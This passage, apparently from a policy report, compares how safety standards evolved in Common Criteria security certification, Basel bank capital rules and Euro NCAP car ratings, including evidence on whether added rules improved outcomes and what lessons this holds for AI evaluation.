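These figures came from people who ran, used or had passed through the scheme, and GAO could not check them against records of flaws because NIAP had never collected any. The laboratories had the information, but they had signed nondisclosure agreements with the vendors who paid them. GAO suggested publishing summaries that would protect individual companies, and the Department of Defense agreed to look for ways to measure the programme's effectiveness.

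Even a full count of fixes would not have shown whether the scheme worked, because a laboratory that finds three flaws may have found them all or missed many more. A better test would compare the serious vulnerabilities found after release in evaluated and unevaluated products of the same type. It would also have to account for the possibility that careful companies are more likely to seek evaluation.

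Without such data, experts mostly argued about value for money. In *The Common Criteria*, Jackson (2007) interviewed Smith, a former evaluation engineer, who said that evaluation schemes did produce more secure products but worried that a company might skip the process as too expensive, and then nobody would benefit. Shapiro was milder by then too. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), he called the scheme sound and no worse than any other inspection process, but not cost-effective.

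### Short profiles and exact conformance

The reform changed what laboratories checked and who decided what to check. The United States moved away from assurance levels towards protection profiles, each of which sets requirements for one type of product and specifies how to test them. For example, a profile might require a program to reject an outdated encryption method, and the laboratory would test this by offering the program that method and confirming that it refuses. Two laboratories should then reach the same result, which is harder to guarantee when each decides how to examine a vendor's design documents.

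Other countries were moving in a similar direction. atsec (2012), an evaluation laboratory, reported from the scheme's annual conference that several member nations planned to move away from assurance levels. The *CCRA Vision Statement* (CCMC, 2012) says that the Common Criteria Management Committee, which manages the international agreement on recognising certificates, unanimously backed "collaborative" profiles, which technical communities would write together. It says the aim was to make commercial products more secure in general without severely affecting their price or availability.

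The new agreement took effect on 8 September 2014, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a summary by BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. It replaced a 2000 agreement under which members recognised each other's certificates up to level 4. Members now recognise evaluations against collaborative profiles, but other product evaluations only up to level 2. Two nations had objected to this limit in 2012. A vendor could still pay for a more thorough evaluation, but had less reason to, because other members no longer had to accept the additional work.

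The United States also favoured a rule called exact conformance. Under this rule, a vendor's security target must contain every requirement that the profile makes compulsory, including any that follow from choices the vendor makes within the profile. It may also contain requirements that the profile lists as optional, but no others. This stops vendors from dropping a troublesome feature that the profile requires and from padding their claims, both of which GAO had found in 2006.

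The idea behind exact conformance was already in the 2014 international agreement, which required evaluators to use collaborative profiles strictly as their writers intended. CCDB's *CC and CEM addenda* (2017) later introduced its formal text for trial use, and Common Criteria's *CC and CEM addenda* (2021), for which NIAP was the technical editor, revised it after feedback.

Newer certificates show the effect. *Comparing certificates*, from the sec-certs database of evaluation records, shows a February 2025 certificate for the operating system Oracle Linux 9.3. The certificate names an operating system profile and two packages of requirements for secure connections, where an older record might give a level. A buyer has to know what those names mean, but can look up the requirements.

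### Did the reform work?

The evidence is strongest for comparability. If two firewalls conform exactly to the same profile, their vendors cannot have chosen entirely different things to test. The comparison is less exact where the profile allows options, but the profile lists those options in advance.

There is much less evidence that evaluations became faster or found more flaws, though there are good reasons to expect both. Shorter documents and specified tests should save time, and a fixed list should prevent a vendor from hiding a flaw by narrowing the evaluation's scope. GAO's 2006 data on evaluation times could serve as a baseline for speed, but NIAP had not collected comparable data on flaws and fixes.

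Critics worry that an evaluation under a short profile will miss dangers the profile does not list. If exact conformance had applied to Windows 2000 in 2002, for example, Microsoft could not have added encrypted network connections to an evaluation under NSA's profile, because the profile did not require them. SAIC would have had less to test, and a weakness in that feature could have gone unnoticed. The certificate would have been easier to compare with others but would have covered less of what customers used.

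With a fixed list of tests, vendors also know what they need to pass. This helps if the tests cover the main dangers, since vendors will fix those problems before paying a laboratory. It helps less against an attacker who looks for whatever the profile omitted. A more open-ended evaluation lets an experienced tester follow a suspicion, but the result depends more on which laboratory does the work.

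Corsec, a consultancy, defended the American approach as "Different, Not Less Secure" in *NIAP’s Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles*. That may be true of a well-chosen profile, because a few relevant tests can reveal more about a product than a large file of documents on how the company writes software. But the claim has to hold for each profile separately, because exact conformance makes a profile's list of requirements binding even if the list is bad.

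The laboratory atsec said in *One year after the Vision Statement* (2013) that it did not reject collaborative profiles or a new agreement. In 2012 it had complained that nobody had settled how the reform would work in detail, and that work on profiles might leave the underlying standard without enough maintenance. Profiles take their vocabulary and methods from that standard, so neglecting it could eventually weaken all of them.

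Exact conformance also does not prevent scope creep by the people who write the profiles. NIAP's *Protection Profile for Application Software* (2021) lists five versions between 2014 and 2021. Revisions added requirements for programs that act as TLS servers, then brought in separate packages of requirements for TLS and SSH, another secure protocol. Some changes only clarified or reorganised the text, and the TLS server rules apply only to products that need them. The additions may well have been worthwhile, but the power to expand an evaluation had moved from each vendor to the people who write the profile, whose additions affect every vendor that uses it.

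### The European scheme in 2026

The EU has kept the Common Criteria but replaced its members' national certification schemes with a single one, called EUCC. The European Commission created EUCC through Implementing Regulation 2024/482, and it has applied since February 2025. Evaluations already under way in the national schemes had until February 2026 to finish. EUCC is voluntary unless another law requires it.

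EUCC certificates have two levels, "substantial" and "high". The level depends on how demanding the laboratory's search for exploitable weaknesses was, and therefore on how capable an attacker the product should withstand. It tells a buyer more than the old level 4 did, because it directly concerns resistance to attack. But EUCC still relies on security targets, so a buyer has to check which features the laboratory attacked and what it assumed about the product's surroundings. A product can earn the "high" level for protecting its encryption keys even if the evaluation left out another feature that the buyer plans to use.

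## Basel bank capital rules: complexity and the prediction of failure

NIAP never counted the flaws that its evaluations caught or missed, but bank failures are hard to overlook. In 2012, two Bank of England economists used the failures of the global financial crisis to test whether decades of added detail had made international bank rules better at distinguishing strong banks from weak ones.

The core safety goal of the Basel rules is for banks to hold enough capital to survive their losses. Capital is mostly the owners' money, which the bank does not have to repay. When borrowers default, capital absorbs the loss first. A bank with £1,000 million of loans and £50 million of capital can lose £50 million before it owes more than it owns.

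The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes the international rules on bank capital. Its agreements, called accords, have no legal force until national authorities adopt them.

### From 30 pages to 616

The committee agreed on the first accord, Basel I, in 1988. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) puts its length at 30 pages. The accord sorted assets into broad classes and gave each class one of five risk weights, from 0 to 100 percent. A bank's staff could do the required calculation with pen and paper by multiplying each asset by its weight, adding up the results to get the bank's "risk-weighted assets", and comparing its capital with that total.

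Broad classes are easy to exploit. If every business loan has the same weight, a bank can replace loans to sound companies with riskier ones that pay more interest, without needing more capital. Banks increasingly took advantage of such gaps in the 1990s, while their own risk models were improving. In 1996 the committee let banks use those models to set capital for trading risks. Basel II, agreed in 2004, extended this to loans and ran to 347 pages. The committee designed the modelling option to produce lower requirements, to reward better risk management.

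Basel III followed in 2010, after the crisis exposed large gaps in Basel II. Its 616 pages include the Basel II text, so the committee added about 270 pages in six years. Page counts understate the change in complexity, since the number of calculations a large bank needed rose from fewer than ten under Basel I to several million. A typical credit model used only 20 to 30 years of data, barely enough to cover one crisis cycle.

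Haldane and Madouros also suspected that supervisors who had to watch many small risks missed the ones that could destroy a bank. UK banks' regulatory returns had grown from about 150 entries in 1974 to more than 7,500 by 2012. Their suspicion is plausible, but the speech doesn't test it.

### The same loans with different capital

Suppose a bank has £600 million of mortgages and £400 million of business loans, and must hold capital equal to 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets. The fixed weights are 50 percent for mortgages and 100 percent for business loans. The bank's own model, built on data from years with few defaults, gives weights of 15 and 60 percent.

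| Method | Risk-weighted assets | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | £700 million | £56 million |
| The bank's own model | £330 million | £26.4 million |

If the bank loses £40 million, it survives with the first amount of capital and fails with the second. The model could still be right, because a careful lender needs less capital than a reckless one. But the bank gains from every optimistic assumption, and a supervisor will struggle to check thousands of them.

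Basel II therefore reduced formal protection for any bank whose model lowered its capital requirement. Whether this eroded safety in practice depends on whether those banks really were safer.

### Which ratio predicted failure?

Kwak (2012) described the debate over simple and complex rules as mostly a shouting match about principles. One side thought simple rules were easier to monitor and harder to game, and the other thought a complicated world needed complicated rules. Haldane and Madouros added data to the debate, drawing on preliminary work by Gerd Gigerenzer and Sujit Kapadia.

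The study covered about 100 banks that had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 later failed, meaning they were wound up or needed government intervention. The study compared two capital measures from before the crisis. The risk-based ratio divides Tier 1 capital, the better-quality kind, by risk-weighted assets. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets and ignores risk, so a government bond counts as much as a speculative loan.

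Failed and surviving banks had similar risk-based ratios, with no statistically significant difference. The failed banks' leverage ratios were on average 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors', a difference unlikely to arise by chance.

Haldane and Madouros then fitted a logit model, which relates a bank's probability of failure, *p*, to its ratio:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × ratio

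A negative *b* means that banks with more capital failed less often. They ran the same test on about 8,500 mostly small US banks.

| Sample | Failures | *b* for the leverage ratio | *b* for the risk-based ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large global banks | 37 | −0.37, significant | −0.16, not significant |
| US banks | 442 | −0.01, not significant | −0.06, significant |

Among the global banks, each extra percentage point on the leverage ratio was associated with about 31 percent lower odds of failure (e^−0.37 ≈ 0.69). When the model included both ratios, the leverage coefficient hardly changed and the risk-based coefficient shrank to −0.07. Among the US banks, the risk-based ratio was the stronger predictor.

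For 45 of the global banks, Haldane and Madouros could also compare different definitions of capital. The table shows how well each ratio explained failure, using McFadden's *R*², a measure of fit where 0 means that the ratio didn't help.

| Capital measure | Divided by risk-weighted assets | Divided by total assets |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 capital | 0.023 | 0.177 |
| Core Tier 1, mainly shareholders' equity | 0.070 | 0.203 |
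| Market value of equity | 0.071 | 0.216 |

The simplest ratio, at the bottom right, predicted bank failures more than nine times as well as the official one at the top left. Most of the improvement came from dropping the risk weights, and a stricter definition of capital added less. Even the best ratio left most of the variation in failures unexplained.

### Doubts about the test

Haldane and Madouros chose the global banks by their size before the crisis, so the sample includes banks that later collapsed, which reduces survivorship bias. The comparison of 45 banks is more vulnerable to this bias because it leaves out banks that were not publicly listed or lacked consistent data.

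The small number of failures matters more, because with only 37, the test could easily have missed a real effect. The risk-based figure was larger for the global banks than for the US banks, but it was statistically significant only for the US banks. All the failures also came from one crisis, and some counted as failures because a government decided to step in. Haldane and Madouros found that the leverage result held after they accounted for economic growth, but they measured growth from 2007 to 2011, when bank failures were slowing it.

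Basel II had barely come into use by the end of 2006, so most of the banks were probably still applying Basel I's weights to their loans. The result is therefore stronger evidence against risk weights than against the complicated models that came later. Supporters of those models could argue that Basel I's cruder weights were to blame for the result.

The US results suggest that risk weights do contain useful information. With both ratios in the model, the leverage figure became positive, at 0.27. Among banks with the same risk-based ratio, those with higher leverage ratios failed more often. This looks absurd until one writes out how the two are related:

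capital/total assets = (capital/risk-weighted assets) × (risk-weighted assets/total assets)

If two banks have the same risk-based ratio, the one with the higher leverage ratio must have riskier assets, as measured by the risk weights. Banks with higher leverage ratios, compared this way, failed more often, as one would expect if the weights were roughly right.

Haldane and Madouros offered two explanations for the reversal. Small banks hold simpler assets, which are easier to weight correctly. US banks were also already subject to a leverage requirement, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets. That incentive is the main objection to relying on leverage alone. In the example above, a 3 percent leverage minimum would require £30 million of capital. The bank could sell all its mortgages, make risky business loans instead, and still need only £30 million. The leverage ratio could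 therefore predict failure less well once it became the main rule and more banks chose their assets with it in mind.

Other research is inconclusive. Haldane and Madouros cite three earlier studies, by the International Monetary Fund, Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues, and Estrella and colleagues, as finding that leverage predicted failure at least as well as risk-based ratios did. This is a weaker claim than the one Haldane and Madouros's own global sample supports.

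They also tested complexity more directly, using five indicators of a US bank's health: capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. They fitted a model to a random sample of banks, used it to predict failures among about 4,300 others, and repeated this 10,000 times. With samples of 100 banks, the five-indicator model did worse than any single indicator, and worse than assuming that every bank had the same chance of failing. With samples of 1,000, it did better than that assumption but still worse than liquidity alone.

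About 5 percent of the US banks failed, so a sample of 100 would contain roughly five failures, far too few to estimate five effects. A supervisor with records on thousands of banks avoids this problem, but a committee writing rules for the largest banks has few failures to study because those banks seldom fail outside a crisis.

### When 32 banks rated the same borrowers

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) used supervisors' data on more than 100 major banks to check the banks' models, and found that average risk weights for loans varied considerably from bank to bank. Up to three quarters of this variation reflected real differences in what the banks owned, as the rules intended. The rest came from the practices of banks and supervisors.

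To isolate those practices, the committee asked 32 large international banks to assess the same hypothetical loans to governments, banks and companies. They largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed about how risky each one was. Their estimates differed most for governments and least for companies. The committee thought the differences might be partly due to a lack of data, because these borrowers rarely default.

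It then calculated how much the differences could change a reported risk-based ratio of 10 percent. Switching to the group's median risk weights would move the ratio by less than one percentage point for 22 of the banks, and by up to two points for the most extreme banks, to as low as 8 percent or as high as 12. The calculation assumes that each bank treats all its loans to these kinds of borrowers as it treated the hypothetical ones.

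Supporters and critics of the models can both use these results. The models ranked borrowers consistently, so they were measuring something real, and most banks' estimates were fairly close together. But two points is a large error when it could decide whether a bank meets its requirement, and investors could not tell from the published ratio which banks were the outliers. The study also could not show whether the median was right, because the banks' estimates would still have matched if they had all underestimated a risk to the same extent.

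### A leverage minimum and an output floor

The committee kept the models but limited their effect, partly by introducing a minimum leverage ratio of 3 percent in Basel III. In the example, this would raise the capital needed from £26.4 million to £30 million, a minimum that applies whatever the model's result.

Haldane and Madouros thought 3 percent was too low, since it let a bank borrow 97 percent of the value of its assets. They calculated that the largest banks would have needed more than 7 percent to guard against failure in the crisis. A threshold of about 4 percent would have best balanced missed failures against false alarms. They found both figures with hindsight, so neither is a reliable guide to the next crisis.

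The final Basel III reforms of 2017 introduced the output floor, which stops the risk-weighted assets a bank calculates with its own models from falling below a set share of the figure under standard weights. If the share were 75 percent, the bank in the example would have to count £525 million instead of £330 million, and would need £42 million of capital. The floor applies to the total, unlike a floor in a scoring scheme, which protects a single item. A model could therefore still badly underestimate the risk of mortgages if its figure for business loans was high enough to compensate.

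The two limits work best alongside risk weights. A leverage minimum protects against errors in banks' models, and risk weights discourage banks from holding too many risky assets. For this reason, Haldane and Madouros wanted to put leverage and risk-based ratios on a more equal footing. They were less keen on floors, which Basel II had already used temporarily, because a bank still has to run all its models and then do a second calculation. They preferred to remove internal models from the rules altogether.

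### Where the limits stood in 2026

The United States moved towards that solution in March 2026. Under its existing rules, the largest banks calculate their capital requirements twice, once with their own models and once with standard weights, and must meet the stricter result. Regulators proposed replacing both with a single standardised calculation, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*. Wilkes (2026), in *Europe's next chore*, treated this as a rejection of the output floor, which would matter much less if banks no longer used their own models for loans.

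The US plan would simplify the calculation but also lower the requirements. Holland & Knight put the overall reduction in the highest-quality capital at up to 4.8 percent for the largest banks. According to Mondaq's *Loosening The Reins* (2026), the new calculation alone would raise capital by an average of 1.4 percent for some banks, but a separate proposal would cut the surcharge on the biggest banks. A government can therefore choose a simpler rule without choosing a stricter one. The proposals ran to more than 1,500 pages and were still not final on 1 December, when Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve expected to vote by the end of the year.

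US regulators had already relaxed the extra leverage requirement for the largest banks. Infobae's *Las autoridades de Estados Unidos aprueban la reforma de capital* (2026) reports that the total leverage requirement for their deposit-taking subsidiaries would be no more than 4 percent. The regulators argued that the old requirement discouraged low-risk business, such as trading government bonds. The same objection applies to a bare leverage ratio, because a bank that needs the same capital for every asset has little reason to hold the safest ones. Some respondents to the consultation wanted to keep capital high, especially after the bank failures of 2023.

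In the UK, most of the final reforms take effect in January 2027 and the rules on banks' own trading models a year later, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA sets out adjustments to its market risk internal model approach*. The Bank of England also planned to relax its leverage rules. The Standard's *Bank of England to cut capital requirements for UK-focused lenders* reported in November that this and other changes would together lower capital requirements by half a percentage point and allow about £175 billion of extra lending.

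The EU had adopted the output floor with transitional relief, and by November it was considering how to change the floor. Walker (2026) found in *Rewriting the output floor* that making the relief permanent would give banks the largest reduction by 2033. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's Report On Banking Competitiveness*, the Commission had also committed in July to removing an additional leverage requirement that supervisors can impose on individual banks. The Commission planned to propose legislation in early 2027.

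Large US banks enter these changes with more than twice as much capital as they held before the financial crisis. The rulebook also grew over that period, so longer rules have not always meant weaker protection. The Bank of England set its overall benchmark by weighing the cost of capital requirements to borrowers against the damage from future crises (*Financial Stability in Focus*). Lower requirements still leave less room for error, and no crisis has yet tested them.

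### Supervisors inside, banks outside

Supervisors added detail to the Basel accords to close gaps that banks had exploited and to fix failures after a crisis. They didn't need the industry's consent, because banks have no seats on the Basel Committee. Everyone in the group behind the 2013 study worked for a central bank, a supervisor or the committee's secretariat. Firms trading favours during drafting therefore can't explain why the accords grew.

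Basel II also gave banks influence by letting them supply the risk estimates that determined their capital requirements. A provider that sets its own criteria for acceptable risk under the draft European AI standard would have similar freedom, though a bank needs its supervisor's approval for the model it uses to produce its estimates.

Banks can also lobby the national authorities that put the accords into effect. The Bank of England's November proposals followed complaints from banks that overlapping rules counted the same risks more than once. Competition between countries strengthens the banks' case. Mondaq's *Commission Communication On The Competitiveness Of The Banking Sector* reports that delays and departures from Basel III elsewhere had increased concern about EU banks' competitive position. The UK delayed its rules on trading models partly to see what other countries would do.

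In the United States, a lawsuit by Better Markets accuses Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, of meeting secretly with the heads of large banks to manipulate the new rules. The allegation remains unproven, and *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* (Perera, 2026) reported in November that Bowman and the Federal Reserve had asked the judge to dismiss the case because the rules were still pending.

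## Euro NCAP car ratings: a test programme that widened

Cars crash every day, whereas large banks seldom fail outside a crisis, so researchers can check a car's safety score against a steady count of injuries. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) has tested popular cars since 1997 and gives each one up to five stars. The rating is meant to guide buyers and is separate from the legal approval a car needs before it goes on sale.

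Euro NCAP may be a counter-example to the idea that added scope erodes safety. Its tests have expanded from crashes to include driver assistance and rescue, and over the same period cars became much better at protecting people.

### From crash tests to rescue information

Van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues (2016) tell the programme's history in *The European New Car Assessment Programme*. Several of them work for Euro NCAP or its members, which include governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups. When the programme began, European law required only one full-scale crash test, which limited how far the steering column could move into the cabin. Euro NCAP published its first results, for seven small cars, in February 1997, and some carmakers attacked the results. In July 1997 a Volvo earned four stars, then the maximum, for protecting its occupants, which critics had claimed no car could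 ever do.

The original tests already used child dummies and checked how badly a car's front would injure a pedestrian, so neither subject was a later addition. The main additions were these:

| Year | What Euro NCAP added |
|---|---|
| 2000 | An optional side impact with a pole |
| 2002 | Seat-belt reminders |
| 2003 | A separate star rating for child protection |
| 2009 | Whiplash, stability control and speed limiters, within a single overall rating |
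| 2014 | Automatic emergency braking |
| 2020 | Rescue information and braking at junctions |
| 2026 | A new structure covering driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and rescue |

Injury data prompted some of these changes. Side impacts with poles were uncommon but caused a disproportionate share of deaths, and a growing proportion of people killed or seriously hurt had not worn a seat belt. The 2009 change was also a response to the fact that by 2007 so many cars had five stars for adult protection that the rating no longer distinguished them well, and the media were losing interest. This gives a programme a reason to add tests even if the old ones still work.

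### Who sets the requirements

A Rating Group drafts the rating scheme and Euro NCAP's board approves it. Euro NCAP (2023) lists the 15 people who designed the 2026 version. They came from Euro NCAP's staff, government bodies, motoring clubs, test institutes and consumer groups, and none represented a carmaker.

Carmakers still have influence. They sponsor tests of their own cars, and industry engineers take part in technical work. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, a 2026 paper for the crash protection working groups, has authors from Volvo Cars and a restraint supplier. Carmakers' representatives may watch the tests, but under Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection OEM Data*, laboratory staff can remove anyone who keeps interfering with the set-up.

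The programme also needs carmakers to respond to its targets, so it considers what they can achieve. The Rating Group set the 2026 thresholds using recent cars' results and predictions of future performance. This makes the targets realistic, but it also means a five-star threshold partly reflects what the industry is ready to build.

### A minimum in every area

The overall rating introduced in 2009 gave a car a percentage score in each of four areas. Van Ratingen (2008), then the programme's secretary general, explained the calculation in *The Changing Outlook of Euro NCAP*. The weighted score was

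*S* = 0.5*A* + 0.2*C* + 0.2*P* + 0.1*D*

where *A* is adult protection, *C* child protection, *P* pedestrian protection and *D* driver assistance, which also covered seat-belt reminders. For each star level, a car needed a minimum weighted score and a minimum in every area. Euro NCAP phased in the minimums for five stars, and Euro NCAP's *Assessment Protocol* (2020) shows how they later changed.

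| Area | 2009 | 2010 | Planned for 2012 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult protection | 75% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Child protection | 70% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Pedestrian protection | 25% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Driver assistance | 60% | 60% | 60% | 70% |

The minimums prevent high scores in some areas from making up for a low score in another. For example, a hypothetical car that scores 95 for adults, 90 for children, 90 for driver assistance and 30 for pedestrians has a plain average of 76. It would pass a test that required only an average of 70, but fail one that also required at least 60 in each area.

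With Euro NCAP's weights, the same car scores 80.5, enough for five stars even under the overall threshold planned for 2012. But under the pedestrian floors, the unchanged car would have received five stars in 2009, four in 2010 and three in 2012. AILuminate's overall grade has no such floor, and the Basel output floor applies only to a bank's total.

Minimum scores now largely determine the rating. Under Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026), a car's stars depend on the worst of its scores in four stages: Safe Driving, Crash Avoidance, Crash Protection and Post-Crash Safety. Euro NCAP uses weights only to pick the best car in each class. Five stars will eventually require 80 percent in every stage. For 2026, they require 60 percent in Safe Driving, 70 percent in Crash Avoidance and 80 percent in Crash Protection.

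Euro NCAP rounds stage scores down, so a car that scores 79.9 misses a threshold of 80. To make ratings more stable, it now lets up to five surplus points from one of the first three stages make up a shortfall in a neighbouring stage. A car with 85 in Crash Avoidance could therefore earn five stars with only 75 in Crash Protection, if it met the other requirements.

### Did Euro NCAP relax its crash requirements?

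Crash protection became easier to satisfy on paper at least twice, though the overall trend was towards stricter requirements.

The 2009 rating required a lower minimum adult-protection score for five stars than the 2010 rating did. It also dropped a rule that balanced frontal and side protection. Instead, a car got no points for a crash test if a dummy's readings for a critical part of the body exceeded a set limit. Adult protection was worth 36 points, eight of them for the side-barrier test. A car could score zero on that test, get full marks elsewhere and still earn 28 points, or 78 percent, which met the five-star minimum for adult protection in 2009 but not in 2010.

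Few cars were likely to gain a star under the new rules. Van Ratingen applied them to 127 cars that Euro NCAP had already tested, estimating the missing results. Three of the 67 cars with four stars for adult protection would have gained a fifth under the 2009 rules, and none under the 2010 rules. Only 18 of the 60 five-star cars would have kept all their stars under the 2009 rules. Euro NCAP (2010) confirmed that the higher floors took effect as planned.

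The change for pedestrians lasted longer. By 2020 their area, which now included cyclists, had 36 points for impact tests and 18 for technology that brakes or steers to avoid hitting someone. A car could therefore offset points lost for a dangerous bonnet with good avoidance technology. To limit this, Euro NCAP gave no technology points to cars below a minimum impact score. It had set this minimum at 22 points (61 percent), close to the floor planned for 2012, but lowered it to 18 (50 percent) in June 2020. Euro NCAP (2020) attributed that round of amendments mainly to the pandemic's effects on the industry and on test development.

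A car could now earn five stars with a front end that would previously have ruled it out. In German crash data cited by van Ratingen and colleagues, each additional impact point was associated with a 2.5 percent lower chance that an injured pedestrian would die. On that estimate, losing four points would raise the chance of death by about 10 percent. But the lower minimum also gave makers of cars with 18 to 21 points a reason to fit automatic braking, which might prevent some collisions, so the change did not necessarily make pedestrians less safe overall.

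The 2026 structure may loosen the requirements further. Crash Protection has 80 points for people in the car and 20 for people outside it. A car with all 20 points for people outside needs only 60 of the 80 occupant points, or 75 percent. With five more points from Crash Avoidance, it needs only 55, or 69 percent. Child protection also no longer has its own minimum score, because Euro NCAP spread its parts over several stages, though cars that don't meet the basic requirements for carrying children still lose points.

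Percentages from different years are not directly comparable, since the tests have changed too. The new scheme keeps a rule from the previous one that limits a car to four stars if a crash test shows a "red" result for any listed part of the body. Euro NCAP acknowledged in 2023 that it did not yet know all the drawbacks of the new scheme and might add further restrictions.

### Do cars with more stars protect people better?

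Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall (2010) compared Euro NCAP's ratings with Swedish police and insurance records. They studied crashes between two cars, which made it easier to allow for crash speed and meant they didn't need to know how far either car had travelled. For example, in 100 crashes between one model and other cars, both drivers might be injured in 20, only the model's driver in 10 and only the other driver in 20. The model's drivers would then have been injured 30 times and the other drivers 40 times, so the model's relative risk would be 0.75.

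*Developments in car crash safety* (Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, 2019) repeated an earlier comparison of five-star and two-star cars, using 202,360 two-car crashes and hospital data on 57,863 injured occupants. The earlier comparison had found that people in five-star cars had a lower risk of injury, and that the difference was largest for deaths.

| Reduction in risk, five stars compared with two | 2010 study | 2019 study |
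|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 10% ± 2.5 | Not given here |
| Serious or fatal injury | 23% ± 8 | 22% ± 4 |
| Fatal injury | 68% ± 32 | 40% ± 16 |
| Permanent medical impairment | Not given here | 42% ± 4 |

The estimates for serious and fatal injuries are almost identical. The estimates for deaths alone differ more, but their ranges overlap, and both are uncertain because deaths are rare.

Earlier work had reached similar conclusions. *How do Euro NCAP results correlate with real-life injury risks?*, by Lie and Tingvall, found that cars with three or four stars were about 30 percent safer than two-star or unrated cars in severe and fatal crashes, but found no significant difference for minor injuries. *Comparison of Euro NCAP test results with Folksam car model safety ratings*, by Lie, Kullgren and Tingvall (2005), put the reduction in severe or fatal injury at 12 percent for each additional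 star.

A 2010 study, by contrast, found no statistically significant relationship between Euro NCAP scores and death or severe injury. In frontal crashes, drivers of cars with the second-best colour rating for head protection had 0.6 times the odds of a serious head injury compared with drivers of the best-rated cars. But the uncertainty range was 0.2 to 1.7, so the result is compatible with the best-rated cars being much safer or much more dangerous. The study is weak evidence against the ratings, but not every part of a score has been shown to work.

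### What else could explain the difference

When a heavy car collides with a light one, the heavy car protects its occupants better but may put the other driver at greater risk. The 2010 Swedish study adjusted for mass. That adjustment still matters because cars have become about 150 kg heavier, according to Euro NCAP's *69th Stapp Keynote Presentation* (2025).

The effect of model year is harder to separate from that of star ratings. Five-star cars tend to be newer, and new European laws on frontal and side impacts took effect in 1998, soon after Euro NCAP began, so some of the improvement might have happened without the ratings. The 2019 study found an 88 percent lower risk of death in cars launched in 2015–18 than in those from 1980–84, but much of the time between those two groups passed before Euro NCAP existed.

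Comparing two cars in the same crash also does not remove differences in the occupants' age, health or use of seat belts. If cautious people buy five-star cars and always wear belts, the cars will look safer than they are. The researchers had ties to the programme. Lie and Tingvall worked for the Swedish road authority, one of its first members, and Kullgren worked for the insurer Folksam. But the injury counts came from police, insurers and hospitals rather than from Euro NCAP.

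These studies can validate only part of today's rating, because they measure how well a car protects people in a crash and leave out crashes that were avoided. The technology that Euro NCAP added needs separate evidence, which exists for some of it. A study in European cities found that about 80 percent of drivers who would not otherwise wear a seat belt did so when the car had a light and a loud reminder. Euro NCAP and its Australasian counterpart pooled data from six countries and found that low-speed automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes by 38 percent.

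### Designing for the test and switching off the aids

Carmakers can improve a score without improving safety to the same extent. In the frontal test, the dummies' knees always hit the same small areas below the dashboard. Manufacturers cleared those areas of hard parts, but people's knees hit other areas in real crashes. Euro NCAP responded by inspecting the whole area and deducting points for hazards. It also tested only the best-selling version of a car, and manufacturers could sell less well-equipped versions in other countries. From 2007 the programme gradually required them to fit the tested equipment across Europe.

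The benefits of some electronic aids are less certain. Speed assistance earns up to 20 of the 100 points in Safe Driving, but the European Transport Safety Council's *Euro NCAP* (2026) warns that its effectiveness depends on reliable speed-limit information. A driver who gets false warnings may turn the system off. The Brake Report's *Euro NCAP unveils major 2026 safety testing protocols* says new road tests are partly a response to complaints about intrusive systems. Euro NCAP can also withhold a rating if it finds a car's interventions unacceptable to drivers. These checks should help, but measuring how many owners leave each system on would be a better test.

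Ratings also go out of date. Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Rating* (2025) keeps a rating valid for the rest of the current test period and the next two, or roughly six to nine years with the new three-year periods. The average car in the EU is 12.5 years old, so many used-car buyers will see an expired rating or compare stars from different years. Keeping the tests fixed would make old and new cars easier to compare but give manufacturers less reason to improve.

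### What AI evaluation lacks

AI evaluators could adopt floors and dated ratings now, but they have no equivalent of Sweden's injury records. Police and hospitals there record crashes whatever the car's rating, and researchers can link injuries to a car model. Providers' incident reports under the EU code may eventually supply some of this data for AI, but they cover only serious incidents that a provider knows about. Evaluators would also need to know how much people use each system, because two AI systems are not usually involved in the same accident, as two cars are in a collision.

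A provider can also change an AI model within weeks, while a car's body stays much the same after sale. Unlike a crash barrier, a person who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon will look for its weak points. An AI benchmark would therefore need frequent checks against real harm, because harm data that arrived years later, as crash data often does, might describe a system no longer in use.

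## What the cases share, and which process safeguards have worked

Of the eight cases, only Basel and Euro NCAP have long records of the harm their rules are meant to prevent. The evidence in the other six comes from comparing drafts, inspecting evaluations or attacking products.

| Case | What changed | Effect on the core goal | Strength of the evidence | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
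| European AI standards | Many projects beyond the Commission's request | High-risk duties now start in December 2027 and August 2028, at least a year late | Weak: clear dates, unclear cause | A political choice to relieve business |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Mandatory risks cut from six to four, other duties tightened | Mixed | Fair: dated drafts, no outcomes | The risks did not fit the legal definition |
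| NIST profile and AILuminate | NIST halved its actions; AILuminate went from seven tested hazards to twelve | NIST dropped misaligned goals; weapons count for less in AILuminate's overall grade | Fair: dated versions, no outcomes | NIST avoided "speculative" risks; MLCommons had planned the expansion |
| IPsec | Many options, including encryption without authentication | Attackers could read traffic that relied on that option | Strong on the weakness, none on victims | Poor coordination within the project |
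| TLS 1.3 | Old options removed, a few features added | Better protection | Good: known attacks closed and a new one caught | Better tools and years of published attacks |
| Common Criteria | Vendors chose what to test, then fixed profiles limited them | Certificates easier to compare; effect on flaws unknown | Weak: no records of flaws | Threats grew while requirements stood still |
| Basel | From 30 pages to 616, with banks' own models | Mixed: risk weights did poorly for large banks and better for small ones | Outcome data, but from few large failures | Basel I's weights were too crude |
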